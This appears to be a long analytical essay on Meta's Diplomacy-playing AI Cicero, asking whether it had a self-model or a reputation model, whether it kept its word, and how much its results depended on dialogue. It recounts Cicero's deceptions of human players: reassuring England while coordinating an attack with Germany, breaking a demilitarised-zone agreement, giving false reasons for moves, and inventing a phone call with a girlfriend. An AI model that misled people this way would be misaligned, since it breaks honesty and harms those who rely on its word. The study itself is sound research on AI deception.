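To count these effects, the filter would have needed a reputation model to estimate how each message, and what Cicero did about it afterwards, would change other players' willingness to help on later turns. Cicero could respond to the damage only after Germany's complaints or moves had changed the imitation model's predictions.

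## Do these parts add up to a self-model?

Cicero's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, identified its main limitation. They wrote that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of players' moves for the current turn, and "did not model how its dialogue might affect the relationship with other players" over a game. They thought modelling this might have let Cicero use dialogue more strategically. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reaches a similar conclusion. Cicero won most of the games in that study, but the paper still calls for systems that understand how relationships develop.

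Taken literally, the concession means that Cicero had no reputation model, since such a model predicts how an agent's actions will change other players' trust in it. But some of Cicero's components learned from people who did protect their reputations, and those components may have picked up part of that skill without anyone intending it. It is also debatable whether the two lower grades, which Cicero did reach, count as self-models.

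### What Cicero could remember of its promises

An agent that guards its reputation needs some record of what it promised and what it then did. Cicero had no separate store of promises. Its language models took the text of the game as input each time they ran, and the team cut that text to 2,048 tokens. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so fitting them all would have left about seven tokens for each, even without the board position and recent orders that the input also had to hold.

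Old orders may have disappeared even sooner. Bakhtin and colleagues print a sample input for Turkey in autumn 1902, and its order history goes back only to the spring of that year. A model can infer from an input like this that Turkey promised support in the spring and did not give it. If Turkey broke a promise in 1901, the orders that broke it are missing, and the only remaining evidence is what the players wrote about it afterwards, if those messages still fit in the input.

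Cicero could also lose track of its own advice. In one game, it asked whether Italy, played by one of Cicero's developers, could move one unit from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy said that this was the plan, but Cicero then objected to the move to Venice. Italy protested at the change of mind, and also offered support into the Aegean and said that Venice would hold. Cicero replied that in that case all was well, and accepted the support.

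The original suggestion may still have been in the model's input, so forgetting is not the only possible cause. Cicero's reply to the protest is more revealing, because Italy had just reminded it of the suggestion and it still did not explain why it had changed its advice. A player with a record of its own advice could at least have said that the position looked different. People also contradict themselves, especially when they have five minutes to write to six players, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

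### What a broken promise cost

The lack of a record matters more because Cicero's value function did not take messages as input, so the trust lost by breaking a promise did not directly lower its estimates.

Breaking a promise did carry a small indirect penalty, because Cicero gave a bonus to moves that its imitation model rated as likely. Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and has promised to support Germany, and the model gives 99% probability to that support and 1% to a move that breaks the promise. The bonus then favours the support by $0.003 \times \ln 99$, or about 0.014, so Cicero would break the promise for any gain above 1.4% of the points in the game.

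This penalty depends on how unusual it would be for a person to break the promise, not on what Germany would do next. If the model is equally certain in spring 1901 and autumn 1908 that a person would keep the promise, the penalty is the same, although Germany has fifteen more turns to retaliate in the first case and none in the second. The penalty should still fall late in the game if people break more promises then, because the model would be less certain. Cicero would then time its betrayals as people usually do, without having worked out when a betrayal was safe.

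### Seven machines and a list of blocked words

Cicero was far from having an integrated self-model, in which changing one entry would change the agent's orders, messages and later account of events.

In the league, Meta used six machines to write Cicero's messages, one for each other player, and a seventh to keep its orders up to date. Bakhtin and colleagues call the six "recipient sub-agents". Each could rerun the planner when its partner wrote, and the planner relied on random sampling, so the machine writing to Germany could have one plan for Austria while the machine writing to Russia had another. If an engineer had changed the plan on one of them, the plans on the others would have stayed the same.

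Using several machines does not in itself rule out an integrated self-model. Meta used them for speed, since a message could take 30 seconds to generate, and seven machines could in principle all read one central description of the agent. But Cicero's machines shared only their trained models and the record of the game. That record was the closest thing Cicero had to a common memory, and altering an old message in it could have affected every machine. However, it was only a transcript, with no entries for Cicero's commitments or which players trusted Cicero.

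Bakhtin and colleagues also left the plan out of the model that decided when to write to a player, partly so that conversations could run in parallel. They acknowledged that Cicero might therefore stay silent when its plan called for a message. To compensate, they added the rule about writing to planned partners, but after the first two game years the rule accounted for less than about 16% of messages. Most of the time, then, Cicero chose whom to message without using its plan.

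Cicero's dialogue model, not its planner, wrote the explanations of its moves. The dialogue model had the planned orders but not the scores the planner had compared when choosing them, so if a message began "I moved to the English Channel because", it could only finish the sentence with the kind of reason a person might give. The team found that it explained complicated plans badly, and trained one of the 16 nonsense classifiers on invented justifications. In the league, that classifier flagged about 19% of candidate messages, the second-highest rate of the 16, though it presumably caught other faults as well.

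Cicero had even less information about itself outside the game. Diplomacy players chat about their lives, their previous games and problems with the website, and the dialogue model learned to do the same. It had no facts to base such remarks on, so it made them up. From practice games, the team collected roughly 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in these remarks, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", and blocked messages that contained them. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from the first fifteen league games, the list caught ten. The list was incomplete, and a message about an invented phone call got through.

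An agent with a self-model could have checked such a remark against its own circumstances and found it false. It would still have needed something else to say, since a truthful answer might have revealed that it was a program. Cicero had no description of its circumstances to check remarks against, so its designers looked for suspicious words.

### What Cicero may have learned from people

This list of missing parts arguably understates what Cicero could do. Its imitation model learned from thousands of games in which people made promises, broke them and faced the consequences. If Cicero, playing Austria, promised Germany support last turn and then left its army idle, the model's input would include both the promise and the order. Betrayed players often retaliate, so the model should predict a more hostile Germany. The planner would then have a reason to guard Austria's border, and Cicero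 would behave as though it knew it had lost Germany's trust.

The dialogue model may also have learned how to repair the damage. Markus Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero's excuse about not having seen a message in time worked surprisingly well. The other player would often forgive the move as an honest mistake and keep working with Cicero, which was now in a much better position. Cicero had probably copied this tactic from people, since nobody had designed it.

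The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it several times on the same player. A person who has used an excuse in the spring knows it will sound worse in the autumn. Cicero had apparently inherited this way of saving its reputation without the judgement about when it would stop working. Its repetition filter only blocked exact copies of messages sent in the same turn, and no component counted the excuses Germany had already heard.

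Zijlstra's most striking story is about Diplodocus, a no-press agent that could not write messages. Zijlstra was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of Austria's home centres early in the game. Players usually take this as an act of war. Diplodocus then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones, though the support had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read these moves as an offer to cooperate, began to work with Italy, and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

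Diplodocus had no explicit record of how far Austria trusted it, but it had a value function trained, like Cicero's, by self-play that stayed close to human habits. If friendly gestures tend to be followed by open borders, and open borders by gains, the value function could have learned to rate positions higher after such gestures. An agent that always chose the best-looking next move might then win a player's trust and exploit it without ever representing trust. But this account covers one game and comes from the player who lost out, and unrelated decisions can look like a scheme afterwards.

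Jonathan May, one of the researchers who studied Cicero's later games, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its words do not reflect what it is doing. The first point is compatible with the argument for inherited skill, because copied words can still be useful. The second is too strong for a single turn, since experts judged about 93% of the dialogue model's messages consistent with its plan. It is fairer for a whole game, in which Cicero's plans kept changing and it made offers about later turns without a plan behind them.

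### Telling a copied habit from a reputation model

Copied habits and a reputation model can produce the same behaviour after a betrayal, but they differ in what the agent can work out beforehand. Cicero's imitation model might predict that Germany would attack once it had been betrayed, but the planner never used the model to predict how Germany would respond to a betrayal that Cicero was only considering.

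Cicero may still have forecast retaliation sometimes. Its intents included predicted orders for both players' next turn, and if Cicero planned to attack Germany, these predictions could include a German counterattack. But Cicero made them after the planner had chosen its move, so they could affect what it said but not whether it attacked.

Researchers could look for inherited skill by altering the record of Cicero's past conduct. The experiment is practical because Meta published Cicero's code and others have run their own copies. In one possible test, Germany attacked Silesia last turn and failed, while Cicero's Austrian army stayed in Bohemia. Austria had said in one version of the conversation that the army would stay put, and had promised in the other to support the attack. The board and orders are identical in both versions, but Austria has broken a promise only in the second.

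The researchers should leave out any complaint from Germany. In the published example, Cicero's forecast changed because England said it could not trust France, so the example does not show whether Cicero would have expected trouble from France's conduct alone.

Two further changes would separate the explanations. First, researchers could put the broken promise so far back that the messages and orders no longer fit in the input, while keeping the current board the same. Second, they could test Cicero before it breaks a promise, in positions where it will need Germany's help later and in positions where it will not. They would run each of these positions with and without the promise, hold Germany's moves for the current turn fixed, and measure how large a gain it takes to make Cicero attack.

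| Change | If Cicero only copied human habits | If Cicero had a reputation model |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn's order now breaks a promise | It predicts a more hostile Germany | It predicts a more hostile Germany |
| The broken promise no longer fits in the input | The effect disappears | The effect remains until Austria regains trust |
| Cicero will need Germany more in later turns | The promise adds about the same small bonus | The promise deters an attack more strongly |

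Bakhtin and colleagues report no test of this kind. The last two results are fairly predictable from the design, because Cicero had no memory outside its input and no term for the future value of trust. The first is harder to predict. The imitation model had the information it needed whenever the promise and the order were both recent, but the published results do not show whether the model used it.

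A positive result would not show what caused it. The imitation model might have formed an internal estimate of how far Germany trusted Austria, much as the transformers in *Beliefs in Feedback* formed estimates of each agent's hidden state. Or it might have learned a simpler pattern, such as that hostile orders tend to follow when an attack fails after friendly messages. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network for an estimate of trust, change it, and see whether the predicted orders changed as expected. Even if they found one, Cicero's planner would have received only the resulting predictions, and could not have calculated how a new betrayal would change the estimate.

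### Is "England" Cicero?

When Cicero played England, its plan was a list of orders under England's name, in the same notation it used for every other country. In the Reddit exchange between ClayStep and MetaAI_Official, David Wu said that Cicero used the same planning engine to find its own moves and moves to suggest to other players. This raises the question of whether the plan represented Cicero itself or only a player that Cicero controlled.

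Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, draws a related distinction between knowing a fact about oneself and knowing that the fact applies to oneself. His example comes from the philosopher John Perry, who notices that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and then realises that he is the one making the mess. Perry has a true belief about the person with the leaking bag from the start, but he has a reason to check his own bag only after he realises that he is that person. Ward calls this second kind of knowledge *self-locating* and suggests that it could be tested in AI systems because it changes what they do.

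By that behavioural standard, Cicero treated England's plan as its own. England's plan looked like the one it predicted for Germany, but the software used them differently. If Cicero predicted that Germany would enter Denmark, it looked for the best response, whereas if it chose to enter Denmark itself, it submitted the order and wrote messages that fitted it.

Cicero's software supplied the country it was playing, though, so Cicero did not have to discover which player it was. The planner then chose orders for that country. Perry could be wrong about who was spilling the sugar and then correct himself, and the four-legged robot at Cornell could similarly discover that its leg had become shorter. Nothing in Cicero's published design would have let it discover that it was wrong about which country it was playing.

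The representation also described the country Cicero was playing more than Cicero itself. If Meta had moved Cicero from England to France halfway through a game and given it France's conversations, it would have continued as France, using France's promises and quarrels as its past and keeping nothing from its time as England. The planner had one setting specific to Cicero, the low anchor strength of 0.003 that it used to choose Cicero's own moves. The designers had fixed this number, and Cicero could not revise it by observing itself.

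The plan therefore represented Cicero only in its role as England. That is enough for an own-plan representation, which only has to cover what the agent is about to do. An agent would need more if it had to consider how people treat it as a machine, or how its reputation would carry over into another game.

### A strict and a functional reading

On a strict reading, an agent has a self-model only if it has an integrated one. Metzinger's definition, a consistent model of the system as a whole, points in this direction. On a functional reading, any representation of itself that guides an agent's actions counts. The evidence about Cicero gives a different answer at each grade:

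| Grade | What Cicero had | Did it reach the grade? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-plan representation | Orders for the current turn, which the dialogue model used to write messages | Yes |
| Partner-expectation model | A separate prediction of its own moves for each partner | Yes, for the current turn |
| Reputation model | Perhaps some learned sensitivity to recent broken promises, but no forecast of how a new one would change trust | No |
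| Integrated self-model | A shared game record, but separate plans, and explanations that did not come from the planner | No |

Under the strict reading, Cicero had no self-model. But this reading puts Cicero in the same category as a chatbot that imitates Diplomacy players without any plan, even though Cicero's messages changed when its plan did. The functional reading distinguishes the two, but it is very easy to meet. A driverless car that signals before it turns also has a stored plan that another component reads. Calling this a self-model is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the car, or Cicero, represents itself as an agent with a past.

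Commentators on Cicero have mostly asked how it represented other people's minds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote in Communications of the ACM that human players presumably have thoughts such as "France thinks that Belgium is moving to Holland". In their view, Cicero succeeded "without directly formulating or representing these kinds of thoughts". They were impressed by the system but attributed its success largely to a complicated structure of specialised modules, hand-designed by experts.

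Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2024) take a more generous view of Cicero in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*. They note that others have described its approach as an elementary theory of mind, and quote one of its researchers as saying that the substance of the work was "understanding the beliefs, goals and intentions of the other players". They treat Cicero as evidence that language, psychological reasoning and strategic awareness together can be enough for an AI to cooperate with people and pass as human, but they do not examine whether Cicero's predictions amount to beliefs about beliefs.

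The two accounts can be reconciled. Marcus and Davis are right that Cicero did not formulate the thought directly, since it had no sentence or symbol meaning "France thinks". But when it predicted France's moves, it used a probability distribution over its own moves to represent what France expected it to do. This distribution covered only moves, so it could not express a thought like "France thinks I am a liar".

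Ward suggests a functional view of agency, in which an AI system is an agent insofar as it adjusts its behaviour as though it had beliefs and goals. This leaves open whether it really has mental states. Cicero often behaved as if it had a plan and knew what its partners expected. It behaved much less as if it knew its own reputation, since it could repeat an excuse to the same player.

Even the lowest grade is open to an objection. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that intentions must be somewhat stable, and that something which changes its plans every few seconds is hardly an agent with intentions. It connects Cicero's broken promises to its short-term view of dialogue, because matching each message to the latest plan does little for a partner if the plan soon changes. Andrew Goff, writing through the MetaAI_Official account, saw the same behaviour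 more favourably. He wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

Both descriptions fit the design. A representation of the agent's own plan only has to guide what the agent does and says at the time, so a short-lived plan qualifies. A commitment has to last long enough to weigh against a better offer. In the same Reddit session as Wu, Adam Lerer said that if a player suggested an unexpected move, Cicero would evaluate it and play it if it was a good idea. The new plan then replaced the old one, and what Cicero had told its other partners mattered only through the small bonus for keeping to what it had said.

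A person who changes plans after making a promise can warn the partner who is relying on it. Cicero had some of the information needed for this. If Cicero, playing Austria, had promised Germany support and then decided to stay put, its planner could still predict that Germany expected the support, because the promise was in their conversation. The planner used that prediction to forecast Germany's move, but no component used it to decide whether to tell Germany that the plan had changed.

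## Did Cicero keep its word?

Meta presented Cicero as honest, but researchers who later read its games called it an expert liar. The difference matters because Cicero's planner could not calculate how much trust it would lose by breaking a promise. If Cicero was honest by design, it may not have needed that calculation, because a player that always keeps its word can leave others to keep track of trust. But if it betrayed allies whenever that gained it something, it took a risk it could not estimate.

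### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero reached human-level performance while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. Meta's publicity went further, and *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the phrase "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative" from the company's promotional video.

Members of the team made a narrower claim. Mike Lewis wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, but added that "sometimes it changes its mind". Alexander Miller wrote in the MetaAI_Official session on Reddit that Cicero did not always do what it had discussed with a player, but did not intentionally lie to mislead anyone. Both statements are about Cicero's intentions when it sends a message. An ally who had only seen the video would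 probably expect Cicero to keep its agreements as well.

The team gave two accounts of why Cicero was honest. Andrew Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, and that it had learned this as the best human players do. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer as saying that the team abandoned deception because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". It could not tell how much a lie would hurt its later cooperation with the player it had lied to.

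Lerer's account fits Cicero's design better. The dialogue model learned to predict human messages, and the self-play training contained no messages, so Cicero could not have learned from its own results that lying was a mistake, though the team could learn that by watching it play. If Lerer is right, the designers made Cicero honest partly because it had no reputation model.

### What the transcripts contain

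*AI Deception*, a survey published in the journal Patterns in May 2024, makes the case against Meta. According to the survey, a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then carries it out. The survey uses Meta's records of Cicero's games to argue that Cicero failed on both counts.

The main example comes from a game that Cicero, playing France, won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Germany and England were both human players, according to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*.

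In their survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before allying with England. In an online summary of their work, they say that Meta's claims of honesty "are false".

The essay *we need to talk about cicero* gives a slightly different account of the same messages, in which Cicero began by asking Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea. The two may therefore not yet have agreed on anything when Cicero reassured England. But the essay also highlights Cicero's last message, which told Germany to move in and mentioned that England thought France was supporting it, a mistake Germany was about to benefit from.

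*AI Deception* gives three more examples:

- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.
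- Cicero's servers once went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues looked for deception and report finding numerous examples, but they do not say how many promises Cicero kept. Their examples show what Cicero could do, but not how often it did it. A later study measured that. The Cicero team made the statements about honesty quoted here before the survey, so they were not responding to its examples.

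### Lies, broken promises, silence and new plans

The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* follows the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan (1977), for whom deceiving someone involves saying something in order to change what they believe. An honest warning has the same aim, so on this account a statement is a lie only if the speaker also thinks it is false.

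Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They ask whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it, and leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals.

Four kinds of conduct can leave a Diplomacy player feeling deceived, and they differ in what they require of the speaker. Suppose again that Austria has told Germany it will support the attack on Silesia.

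| Conduct | Must Austria represent its own plan? | Must it represent what Germany believes? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: Austria promises support while planning to stay put | Yes, or it could not know that the promise is false | Yes, since it is trying to create a false belief |
| Broken commitment: Austria promises support and does not give it, for whatever reason | No | No |
| Withholding: Austria keeps quiet about a planned attack so that Germany will not defend | Yes | Yes, or at least how Germany would react if told |
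| Change of plan: Austria means its promise, then finds a better move | Yes | No, unless it considers whether to warn Germany |

A program that wrote friendly messages and chose its moves by rolling dice would constantly break commitments, but it could not lie about its plans because it would have none. The number of promises an agent breaks is therefore weak evidence about its self-model.

Cicero's value-based filter helped it withhold information. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This description is hard to reconcile with the filter, which forecast the opponent's moves for every message it scored.

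Players can also give away a planned attack by saying less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has played Diplomacy online, writes in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that people talk at length to players they want as allies and become curt with those they are about to attack. A player who suddenly receives much shorter messages should expect a betrayal. He thinks Cicero gained an advantage by avoiding this common mistake and continuing to talk to its victims.

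A change of plan becomes more like deception when the speaker hides it. *we need to talk about cicero* gives the example of two people who have agreed to share a flat, one of whom is then offered a dream job in another town. Most people would forgive that person for backing out if they said so at once, but not if they kept quiet for weeks while the other person kept relying on the agreement. The essay says Cicero never gave such a warning.

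The essay also argues that Park and colleagues demand too much when they say an honest commitment must be upheld. By that standard, even the person who accepts the job and immediately tells their flatmate did not make an honest commitment.

### Could a change of plan explain the England case?

Cicero replanned after every message and kept no record of earlier intents, so an early plan to attack England does not show that it still intended to attack when it reassured England. A human who plotted against England, promised to defend it and then attacked within five minutes would almost certainly have meant to attack all along, but the same sequence is weaker evidence of what Cicero intended when it made the promise.

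The conversation itself could have caused Cicero to change its plan twice, which would answer the obvious objection that both changes would have had to come at convenient moments. In this example, the figures are invented but the steps follow the published design. Suppose an attack on the North Sea is worth 0.30 to France if England leaves it weakly defended and 0.16 if England guards it, while supporting England is worth 0.22 either way.

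| Moment | Predicted chance that England guards the sea | Value of attacking | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero talks to Germany | 40% | 0.244 | Attack |
| England writes that it is worried about an attack | 70% | 0.202 | Support England |
| England accepts Cicero's promise and turns elsewhere | 20% | 0.272 | Attack |

In this example, Cicero's promise to England matches the moves it plans at the time. England then relies on the promise and defends itself less, which makes breaking the promise worth more than keeping it. The result is the same as if Cicero had planned the deception from the start, even though no run of the planner has to treat the promise as a trick.

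The writer Gwern anticipated this kind of problem in a comment that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes, arguing that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property", so components that are each honest can together produce deceptive behaviour. Gwern argued in part that training might have taught Cicero which statements lead to profitable betrayals. The *Notes* object that the dialogue model was not part of that training. The North Sea example does not depend on such learning, because the planner finds the opportunity during the game.

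Cicero could also have given conflicting accounts without changing its plan. The later moves in an intent were only predictions of what people would do, made separately for each conversation. If Cicero was discussing a later turn, its talk with Germany could have led it to predict an attack on England, while its talk with England led it to predict a defence. Each message would then have been sincere in the limited sense that it matched the intent behind it, even if Cicero had not decided on either move.

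Whether Cicero had a plan behind its promise to defend the North Sea depends on which turn the promise was about. All orders in Diplomacy take effect at once, so a player cannot wait to see whether anyone invades before helping. If the promise was for that same turn, Cicero would have needed to order the support in advance, and the intent would have contained its real plan. If the promise was for the following spring, Cicero had no plan behind it.

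The message to England might also have been an error. The dialogue model sometimes contradicted Cicero's plan, and its training data contained few honest messages to the victim of an attack. If Cicero was planning to attack when it reassured England, the message would refute Lewis's statement that all its messages matched its current plans, but it wouldn't show that any component chose the message because it was false.

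These explanations are inferred from Cicero's design and do not establish what happened in this game. They are enough to show that Park and colleagues go too far when they say a change of mind cannot explain it. The order of the messages is consistent with a lasting plan to betray England, but also with a planner that changed its plan twice or with two separate predictions about a later turn.

The best evidence would be Cicero's intent when it wrote to England. *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study of human Diplomacy players, had senders mark whether each message was meant to be true and recipients mark whether they believed it. These labels distinguish a lie from an honest message that the recipient mistrusts. Cicero could not label its own messages, but a log of its intents would serve much the same purpose. Without such a log, researchers could run the published code many times from the same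 conversation and count how often the planner favoured the attack just before Cicero wrote to England.

Even if the intent were sincere, Cicero could still count as deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, which does not require an intention to deceive. Its value-based filter tended to discard messages that would put a victim on guard, and its planner favoured attacks on players who were off guard. Both effects could regularly help Cicero gain from other players' false beliefs. "Premeditated" is a stronger charge because it implies a plan that lasted from the first message to the attack.

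### The other broken promises

The demilitarised zone is easier to explain as a change of plan. Such an agreement usually covers many turns, but Cicero planned only one at a time. *we need to talk about cicero* cites a commenter who suggested that when Cicero promises to keep a region demilitarised, it may only be using a phrase that successful players use in similar positions. This is close to the truth for later turns, but too strong for the current turn, when the dialogue model had Cicero's actual orders.

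Cicero also broke its commitment to Russia, but its explanation was not necessarily a lie. Its planner often assigned a substantial probability to betrayal, so it may have predicted that Russia would attack. However, the dialogue model did not have access to the planner's reasons and would have written something plausible whether or not the planner had predicted an attack.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a similar case that involved no broken promise. Cicero, playing Turkey, told a human player that it would move a fleet into the Black Sea to support them into Romania. It was already giving that support from Bulgaria, so the *Notes* suggest the move's real purpose was to threaten the same player. Cicero told the truth about its move but apparently gave a false reason for it. Its intent contained the move but no reason, so the filter that compared messages with planned orders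 had nothing to check the reason against.

The story about the girlfriend was false, and *AI Deception* suggests that it may have increased the other player's trust by making Cicero seem human. But to lie about its absence, Cicero would have needed some representation of what had really happened, and it had no record of the server failure. The dialogue model probably made the story up, as it did other personal details.

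### How far honesty could replace tracking trust

Cicero's designers had largely settled in advance that it would be honest about its current plan. For that one kind of decision, Cicero did not need a reputation model, because it did not have to compare the immediate gain from a lie with the trust it would lose.

Cicero could choose to abandon an ally on any turn, so honesty was a poor substitute for a reputation model. The player in the earlier example needed no such model because it always kept its promises. Cicero's designers aimed only for its promises to match its plans when it made them. Other players see only its moves, and they lose trust in a player who keeps changing plans much as they would in a liar.

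The earlier example of a faithful Austria, which keeps 95% of its promises, and an opportunist, which keeps 60%, gives a sense of how much this matters. A broken promise lowered Germany's opinion much more than a kept one raised it. The two effects balance when Austria keeps a share $p$ of its promises such that

$$p \ln\frac{0.95}{0.60} = (1-p) \ln\frac{0.40}{0.05}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. If Austria keeps fewer than 82% of its promises, Germany will tend to conclude over time that it is an opportunist.

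Cicero averaged 292 messages per game, or about 18 per turn over a full sixteen rounds. After a promise made halfway through a turn, the planner would run about nine more times. If each run had a 2% chance of dropping the promised move for good, Cicero would keep 83% of such promises. With a 3% chance, it would keep 76%, and Germany would come to see it as an opportunist even if every promise had been sincere. Cicero had no way to judge when a slightly better move was not worth breaking another promise.

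Goff, writing after the announcement, said that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with its allies over the long term. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes this observation but gives it somewhat less weight because Goff seems to be an unusually cooperative player. The observation also does not show whether Cicero benefited from telling the truth about its plans, from keeping the same allies, or from both.

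A fixed rule of honesty also prevents a player from lying on the rare occasions when a lie would help. Mowshowitz thinks Cicero's refusal to mislead on purpose was closer to correct play than most players realise, but was a huge weakness at key moments. In the final turn, for example, a player has no future cooperation to lose. Cicero could still attack an ally then, but its designers did not want it to set up the attack with a false promise.

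Opponents who know the rule can exploit it. Mowshowitz points out that a player could ask Cicero every turn what it was planning. Goff told Vice that Cicero usually gave an honest answer to a direct question, but he did not think this hurt it, because a player who hears an opponent's plans has no reason to believe them. Goff's argument depends on the opponent not knowing that Cicero tells the truth, as in the anonymous league. If players had been able to recognise Cicero, its answers would have become more useful to them with each game, and Cicero could not have detected that its reputation for honesty was giving its plans away.

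## Did Cicero's results depend on talking and on being trusted?

Cicero could not work out how much trust it lost when it broke a promise. How much this harmed its results depends on how much they depended on other players trusting it, or on talking to them at all. The most direct test would be to have Cicero play games with people, sending messages in some and staying silent in others. Meta never tested a silent Cicero with people, for the same reasons it never tested one without intents, as MetaAI_Official explained on Reddit. The evidence comes instead from simulations, the support orders in the league, and later games in which people recorded whom they believed.

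### Silent and talkative agents in simulation

Brown and colleagues had one agent play against six copies of another. They ran 280 games for each pairing, with the single agent playing each country 40 times. Seven equal players would each average 14.3% of the points. The six opponents were either Ciceros or *imitation agents*, which copied strong human players when choosing their moves and the intents behind their messages.

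| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, reading messages but sending none | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Cicero, neither reading nor sending messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
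| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against imitation agents, talking seems to be worth a great deal. Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it stopped sending messages, and rose to 50.4% when it sent four times as many. (Meta used the talkative setting in the league, but turned it off for most of the simulations to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer.)

Brown and colleagues did not trust this result. The number of messages an agent sent predicted its score almost perfectly, while their content had no visible effect. Without intents and filters, Cicero sent more messages of lower quality and scored 35.5%, at least as high as before.

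The imitation agents had learned from human games that friendly messages and friendly moves go together, so they cooperated with anyone who wrote to them often, whatever the messages said. They were also quick to turn on a silent player. An imitation agent that sent no messages scored 1.1% against six that did.

Cicero's planner made it harder to win over in this way, and sending four times as many messages to six Ciceros had no clear effect. Conversation still seemed to help in those games. A Cicero that neither read nor sent messages scored 10.5%, plus or minus about a point, while one that did both scored 14.3%. The test doesn't show whether reading or sending mattered more. The 3.8-point loss from removing conversation was smaller than the 6.1-point loss from using the weaker value function.

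### Support from other players in the league

Talking should help most with support orders, which work only if two players' orders match. Brown and colleagues counted these orders in the league games. They called a support move *coordinated* if the supported unit made that move, and a support *effective* if the turn would have ended differently without it. The counts cover support the player gave to and received from others.

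To estimate what talking added, the team also recorded the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. It did the same for Diplodocus, the no-press agent.

| Orders | Coordinated support moves per game | Effective supports per game |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's final orders | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Cicero's plans before the turn's messages | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Diplodocus's choices in the same positions | 1.58 | 0.98 |
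| Human players | 3.51 | 1.72 |

By this measure, talking during each turn gave Cicero about one extra coordinated support move every two games and about three extra effective supports every eight games. That is a modest gain for an agent that sent about 130 messages a game. Human players coordinated about a third more often than Cicero, although most of them were doing worse on the board and so probably had fewer units to coordinate.

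The comparison understates the effect of talking in one way and overstates it in another. Cicero's plan at the start of a turn already reflected conversations from earlier turns, so the difference leaves out whatever those had achieved. But the team matched these unplayed plans against the orders that the other players gave after talking to Cicero. Suppose Germany was going to attack Silesia, as Cicero expected, and the two then agreed on Tyrolia instead. Cicero's first plan would count as uncoordinated, even though it would have matched Germany's orders if they hadn't talked.

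### Does it matter what the messages say?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested the content of the messages more directly, in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three talkers used the same kind of message throughout a game, and each kind had 60 games:

- Cicero's normal English
- only those messages about moves that a program could translate into a structured notation
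- messages drawn at random from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year

The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each kind of message added, allowing for the country played. Messages about moves added the most, at 0.2 centres (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France rather than Russia, a country of average strength, added 2.8 centres, about 14 times as much.

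The 0.2 is a gain over random messages, which suggests that sensible messages helped Cicero little more than irrelevant ones did. It does not measure what Cicero would lose by saying nothing. USC Viterbi reported the experiment as a sign that negotiation skills play little part in Cicero's talent for the game, but this comparison can't support such a broad conclusion.

Copies of Cicero share a planner and an imitation model, so each can predict the others fairly well from the board. Two of them may find matching orders without discussion, much as copies of DORA did in no-press games. A person doesn't share Cicero's planner and may need to hear the plan, so the experiment probably understates how much language helps Cicero when it plays with people.

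### Twenty-four games with people

The same researchers also ran the 24 games in which two to four people played with copies of Cicero, knowing that a machine was playing. They recruited the players from online Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game had fourteen ten-minute turns and took about three hours.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 games. The supply centres are better evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with every country, and averaged over the seven countries it had about 6.0 centres to their 3.3. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

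People marked their own lies and the lies they suspected from others, and a program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made.

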